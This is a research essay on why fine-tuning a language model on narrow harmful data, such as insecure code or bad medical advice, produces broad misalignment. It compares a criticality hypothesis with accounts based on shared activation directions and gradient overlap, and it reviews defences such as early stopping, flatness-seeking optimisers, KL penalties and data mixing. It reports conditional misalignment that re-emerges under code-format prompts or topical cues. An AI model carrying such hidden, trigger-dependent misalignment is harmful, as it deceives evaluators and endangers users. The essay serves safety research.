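The shortest weight change that raises s by 1 increases the general weight a by 5/26 and b by 1/26. About 96% of the rise comes from the general weight, which also affects other subjects. If both strengths were ten times greater, the weight change would be one-tenth as long, but the general weight would still contribute 96%. The breadth therefore depends on the ratio of the two strengths, not their overall size.

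Soligo and colleagues found that the broadly misaligned solution was more stable than the narrow one. This also fits poorly with an explanation based on fragility, because disturbing a delicate system might well produce a delicate solution. But the comparison only covers the solutions reached at the end of training, so the original model could still have been near a critical point.

### How general is the shared direction?

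Soligo and colleagues had first reported the convergence in 2025. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, describe the method, which extracts a direction from differences between a misaligned model's average activations. Directions from different datasets had cosines mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with a wider range of training data, averaging the cosines over layers:

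| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

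The directions from conversational datasets were similar to each other but had little in common with those from code. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that no single direction represents misalignment in every fine-tune.

Directions with low cosines can still share a component. For example, the advice direction could be h + f and the code direction h − f, where h is a harmful component and f is a format component of equal length. If h and f are perpendicular, the cosine between the two directions is zero, although both contain h. This could reconcile the table with Nadaf's finding that code shares a persona subspace with other subjects, but it would not explain why removing the code direction made the medical model worse.

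The format of the training data affected both behaviour and directions. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as advice or as code, models trained on the code versions were on average 52.5% less misaligned than those trained on the advice versions. Wang and colleagues found that insecure code activated a more distinctive combination of persona features than any of their advice datasets.

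Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models consistently gave less harmful answers to prompts further from the training data. They recorded the original model's activations at the last token of 822 user prompts and defined each prompt's distance as one minus the cosine between its activations and the average activations for the training prompts. Another model scored the answers for harm from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

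This relationship looks very strong partly because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If the relationship is roughly linear, a correlation of about −0.23 across individual prompts would be enough to produce −0.73 across groups of 20. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although the pattern appeared in many layers. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, the closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which may have made harmful answers easier to give.

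The direction of the effect still matters for premise 3. If a disturbance of the weights affected every input equally, distance from the training data would make no difference. Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern in models with 32 billion weights, where fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and evaluation questions in moderately to highly similar directions. The shifts were more similar when the activations had overlapped more before fine-tuning, at least at the last token of the prompt.

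Li and colleagues see the effect of distance as evidence against an "evil persona". They instructed four models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, and found no consistent relationship between harm and distance. The correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 and averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the same models after fine-tuning on insecure code. This shows that fine-tuning does not act like an instruction that applies to every question, but it could still strengthen a persona mainly in situations that resemble the training data.

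The mathematics of gradients connects these findings. For one matrix in the network and one token from each input, the contribution to the tangent kernel is

(a·a′)(b·b′),

where a and a′ are the activations entering the matrix for the two inputs. The vectors b and b′ give how strongly each output responds to changes in what the matrix produces. The first factor is large when the model represents two inputs similarly, which is close to what Li and colleagues measured. The second is large when the two outputs depend on the same internal directions, such as those of a persona. Spillover requires both, so similarity to the training data and shared personas can be parts of one explanation.

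### Could criticality determine the overlap?

A defender of the criticality hypothesis can best reply by accepting that shared directions explain the breadth of the shift and asking why those directions overlap so much. In mean-field theory, the size of the tangent kernel between different inputs, relative to the kernel of an input with itself, depends on the network's phase. Nearness to the edge of chaos could therefore determine the overlap as well as the sensitivity. The cancellation in the linear example would not refute this version of the hypothesis, which concerns the angle between gradients rather than their size.

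The selective response of a magnet near its critical temperature suggests an even stronger form of this explanation. Suppose the collective pattern, in which all the atoms turn together, has a susceptibility of 1,000 and every other pattern has a susceptibility of 1. A push of size 1 whose cosine with the collective pattern is only 0.02 produces a response of 20 along that pattern and about 1 in all other directions combined. Many different pushes would then produce nearly the same broad change. If a persona were a collective pattern of this kind, criticality could explain both why small fine-tunes are effective and why their effects are coherent.

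Some evidence appears to favour this view. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which hardly changed their meaning. In four fine-tuned models, average harm scores still varied widely across the 200 versions of a question, with mean spreads of 52 to 74 points. A direction they had fitted on other prompts predicted part of this variation, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 in the three models they report.

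However, sampling noise could account for much of that spread, since each score was an average over 30 answers. If single answers varied with a standard deviation of 40 points, the highest and lowest of 200 averages would differ by about 40 points even if the added tokens had no effect. Also, the experiment changed the input rather than the weights.

Ordinary overlap between gradients can also produce a collective response without a critical point. If n training examples have gradients of equal length and pairwise cosine r, their tangent kernel has one eigenvalue proportional to 1 + (n − 1)r, for changes that move all the outputs together, and the others are proportional to 1 − r. With 6,000 examples and r = 0.02, training initially moves the shared part of the outputs about 120 times as fast as any difference between examples.

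Nadaf's work also provides a limited test of the magnetic analogy. In the simplest theory of a magnet, the energy curve becomes flat to second order at the critical temperature, so a weak field can change the magnetisation a lot. Nadaf looked for a similar flat direction by moving the weights along the persona directions and measuring how a loss based on the model's behaviour rose. An exponent of 2 indicates an ordinary minimum, while a flat one would give a higher value, such as 4. The measured exponent was 2.001 along the persona directions and 2.002 along random ones. The total curvature was about seven times higher along the persona directions than along random ones. A model's loss is not the energy of a magnet, so this result doesn't exclude criticality, but the test found no flat direction, which would be the most direct counterpart of a critical direction in a magnet.

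The effect of format is a more serious difficulty. Li and colleagues used the same model and content and changed only whether the examples looked like advice or code. The model started at the same distance from a critical point in both cases, yet the amount of misalignment differed greatly. Criticality might set the general level of overlap in a model, but something about the data and the model's representations must determine which inputs overlap.

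Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring, in many models, the finite-depth Lyapunov exponent λ₀ and the cosine between gradients on fine-tuning examples and gradients on unrelated questions. If criticality determines how much these gradients overlap, the cosines should change systematically as λ₀ approaches zero, even for neutral pairs such as a recipe and a tax question. If learned representations determine the overlap, the cosines should depend mainly on the content of each pair, and models with the same λ₀ could have very different cosines. The comparison should use cosines rather than raw inner products because a more sensitive model has larger inner products even when the angles between its gradients are the same.

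An intervention would give stronger evidence than a comparison between models. Researchers could repeat Nadaf's removal of the persona subspace and measure λ₀ before and after. If broad misalignment disappeared while λ₀ stayed the same, a move away from a critical point could not be the cause. They could also push λ₀ away from zero while keeping the persona directions and the model's abilities intact, then fine-tune the altered model until it fitted the same examples as well as the original model. If the resulting misalignment were much narrower, that would support premise 4. If it were equally broad, criticality would explain little of the breadth.

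## Do gentler training and flatter minima prevent broad shifts?

If general sensitivity causes broad misalignment, making a model less sensitive or fine-tuning it more gently should make the shift narrower. Such experiments can test whether sensitivity is the cause, but only if the model still learns the narrow task, because a fine-tune that teaches a model less will usually misalign it less too, whatever the mechanism.

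### Twenty-nine learning-rate schedules

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the rate smoothly after a short warm-up, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better broad alignment than the other, and recorded the largest alignment gap among these pairs on a 100-point scale.

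The largest advantage was 16 points on the eight standard questions, each in three formats, but about 4 points on 200 general questions and 1.5 on 320 prompts from a harmfulness benchmark. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the small number of questions. But they sampled 100 answers to each, so random variation between answers is unlikely to produce a 16-point gap. Models trained with some schedules probably answered those eight questions better, but the advantage did not extend to the larger sets. Overall, lower training loss was correlated with worse alignment (0.84 on the 320 prompts).

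Ordinary changes to the schedule are therefore unlikely to lead this model to a solution that fits the financial data equally well but is much less harmful elsewhere. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' finding that narrow solutions are less stable. However, the experiment provides little evidence about flatness, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure sharpness and all the schedules may have led to the same minimum.

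They also tested whether narrow fine-tuning simply returns a model to its state before instruction and safety training. On the two larger question sets, the misaligned models' typical harmlessness scores usually differed from the pretrained model's. Their scores on individual questions had an average correlation of about 0.30 with the pretrained model's, which therefore explained only about 9% of the variation. Each question's activations before the narrow fine-tune predicted 20–50% of that variation, whether they came from the pretrained or the instruction-trained model. A simple loss of safety training would not explain this pattern.

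### Stopping early and taking smaller steps

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* argues that good training practice can avoid emergent misalignment. It tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. When trained on insecure code, only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly misaligned with both random seeds.

The stopping rule selects the last checkpoint that is not significantly less aligned than the secure-code copy. Progress on the narrow task is

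(C_start − C_now) / (C_start − C_end),

where C is a score for code security on held-out tasks, which falls as the model learns to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, the selected checkpoint had made at least 90% of the full progress. The other two had made 75% and 87%, so all seven had learned most of the task.

These results are compatible with the schedule experiments, because a task score can level off while the training loss keeps falling. For example, when the log-odds of writing insecure code double from 3 to 6, the rate rises only from 95% to 99.8%. Stopping early may work by limiting how far training raises the log-odds, which would help whether broad shifts come from general sensitivity or shared directions.

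The rule also benefits from hindsight, because it selects a checkpoint after testing all of them. Early stopping worked much less well for bad medical advice, which misaligned all 12 models tested. One model had no safe checkpoint, and in the other 11 the last safe checkpoint came within four steps. By then, training loss had dropped by an average of 39% of its eventual fall, and by less than 90% in every model. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 93% average for code, which measures skill at the task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* suggests that medical advice is harder to separate from broad misalignment because it is closer in meaning to the test questions.

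OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so the same study lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default. The alignment gap between the insecure-code and secure-code copies fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the narrow task. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also found that fine-tuning on selected harmless examples damaged safety more at higher learning rates, up to a plateau. Lower learning rates therefore seem to help, but this may be because the weights move less in total.

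Early-stopped models can also have changes that ordinary tests miss. When a system prompt told DeepSeek-V3.1 to be evil, the early-stopped copy gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure-code copy and 74% for the fully trained one. Qwen3-235B retained more of the effect. Under several hostile or code-related prompts, its early-stopped copy was misaligned 43–48% of the time, compared with 21–27% for the secure-code copy and 52–53% for the fully trained one.

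### Flattening the loss

Sharpness-aware minimisation is a more direct test of sensitivity. It looks for weights θ at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change δ:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ).

Guo and colleagues used an adaptive version, ASAM, which scales the allowed change to the size of each weight. They repeated their fine-tuning on ordinary instructions with ASAM and with LoRA, starting from the Llama-3.1-8B copy trained on 10,000 refusal examples:

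| Method | Harmful compliance after 100 examples | After 5,000 | General knowledge after 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 59.6% | 67.6% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 53.2% | 35.8% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

ASAM gave about the same protection at both sizes here, but in a Qwen model with less refusal training its benefit shrank from 54 points to 17. Guo and colleagues attribute the protection to lower sharpness near the output. But both methods also preserved general knowledge, so they may have worked by changing the model less. The comparison fixes the number of examples but not the training loss, so it doesn't show that the models learned the instructions equally well. ASAM also flattened the loss on the new instructions, whereas the behaviour at risk was refusal.

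*Antibody* (2026) proposes that safety training look for weights around which the loss on harmful examples is flat, so that such examples have less influence in a later fine-tune. This would make the model less sensitive to harmful data, but not to weight changes in general.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, tried to make safety training robust to random disturbances. They replaced the loss f with its average over nearby weights:

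f_β(θ) = E[f(θ + βv)] ≈ f(θ) + ½β² tr(H),

where v is a random Gaussian vector, β sets the size of the neighbourhood, and tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures of f. Lowering f_β therefore favours flat regions. Zeroth-order optimisation estimates its gradient by evaluating the loss on either side of the current weights:

g = v [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β).

The method then moves the weights toward the side with the lower loss, without using backpropagation.

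Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B 100 steps of ordinary safety training, followed by ten zeroth-order steps on the four layers where disturbances weakened safety most. They then measured how often the model complied with harmful requests:

| Disturbance | Original model | After ordinary safety training | After zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
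| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Strong weight noise | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Strong activation noise | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

Ordinary safety training accounts for most of the improvement. Under weight noise, the most direct test of sensitivity to the weights, the zeroth-order steps lowered compliance from 12.0% to 10.7%, or by about four requests in 300. Two versions that changed other sets of layers also reached 10.7%, and all three had a perplexity of 9.42, compared with 9.41 before the steps. Their small gain may therefore come from something they shared, perhaps the precision at which Liu and colleagues saved them. When the steps changed all the layers, compliance stayed at 12.0%.

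Ten steps may be too few to flatten the loss much, since they cover at most 80 random directions in a model with eight billion weights. Liu and colleagues also did not fine-tune the models afterwards, so the experiment does not show whether a flatter safety loss would limit emergent misalignment.

### Penalties and added data

Other defences change what fine-tuning rewards. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several of them on Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned it separately on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, and measured harmful answers both to general questions and within the subject of the training data. Averaged over the four datasets, the results were:

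| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers within the subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Penalty on changed word probabilities | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Penalty on changed activations | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Adding an "evil" direction during training | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Telling the model to be evil during training | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
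| Mixing in random ordinary examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Mixing in selected ordinary examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The penalty on word probabilities adds λD_KL to the training loss, where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' predictions on the training data. It nearly eliminated broad misalignment but also roughly halved the narrow behaviour. It also blocked some harmless learning. On three versions of an algebra task that swapped the meanings of the arithmetic symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy, while the penalised model stayed at 0–1%. However, the penalised model did slightly better than the ordinarily fine-tuned one at answering questions in Faroese.

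Adding an "evil" direction to the activations during training reduces the pressure on the weights to learn that direction. It also reduced narrow misalignment on most of the datasets. When a smaller Qwen model with a starting accuracy of 66.3% was trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, it reached 90.7% without the added direction but fell to 38.3% with the direction added at the same strength.

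The penalty on activations had almost no effect on either broad or narrow misalignment, so it was probably too weak to constrain the model.

Mixing selected examples into the harmful data worked best overall, with only 5% as many selected examples as harmful ones. Kaczér and colleagues chose ordinary answers, excluding refusals, to which an aligned model assigned a much higher probability than models misaligned on other datasets did. The model still learned the narrow behaviour fully, while broad misalignment fell by about 95%. General sensitivity alone can't easily explain this, because every fine-tune began from the same model.

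The earlier example of a harmful medical answer, with the score 5a + b, suggests how this works. If added examples from other subjects hold the general weight a fixed, training can raise the score only through b, which affects only medicine. Raising the score by 1 then takes a weight change of length 1, about five times the length of the shortest change using both weights. In this example, the added data make the shift narrower even though the weights move further. Researchers could test whether the same happens in language models by measuring the length of the weight change with and without the added examples.

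But data mixing may only restrict the situations in which misalignment appears. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. With the same prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when 20% of the examples were insecure code. Models fine-tuned first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful examples could also appear aligned on standard questions but were misaligned when prompts contained cues related to code.

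Prompts that touched on the subject of the training data had a similar effect. After GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes, it gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues note that mixing can still reduce misalignment when such cues are present. The misalignment that remains depends strongly on how closely the prompt resembles the training data, as the overlap account predicts.

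The results for individual questions are also evidence against a single transition. As the share of insecure code increased, misalignment rose steadily on some questions, appeared abruptly on others, and rose and then fell on still others. If the whole model had crossed one threshold, the answers to all the questions should have changed at about the same share.

### Less sensitive or less critical?

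Even if flattening the loss did prevent broad misalignment, this would support an explanation based on sensitivity in general, not criticality in particular, because the loss can become much flatter without the network moving relative to the edge of chaos. In the earlier example of a network that multiplies its input by two weights, λ₀ was zero whether the weights were 10 and 0.1 or both 1, but the loss is about fifty times flatter with the second pair. For an input of 1 and a squared-error loss that has reached zero, the sum of the curvatures is w₁² + w₂², which is about 100 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

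Smaller steps and added data are no better as tests of criticality, because they don't change the starting model. No published experiment appears to have changed a model's distance from the edge of chaos and then measured emergent misalignment. Vock and Meisel's criticality loss could be used to do this, but they applied it to image networks, and it might need changes for language models.

The test suggested earlier, run on copies of a language model with λ₀ below, near and above zero, could also separate criticality from general sensitivity. If criticality causes the breadth of the shift, misalignment should peak near λ₀ = 0. If general sensitivity causes it, misalignment should keep rising into the chaotic phase, as the effect of independent weight noise does in mean-field theory. If shared directions cause it, λ₀ should have little effect on misalignment, as long as the copies represent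 the training and test questions in the same way.
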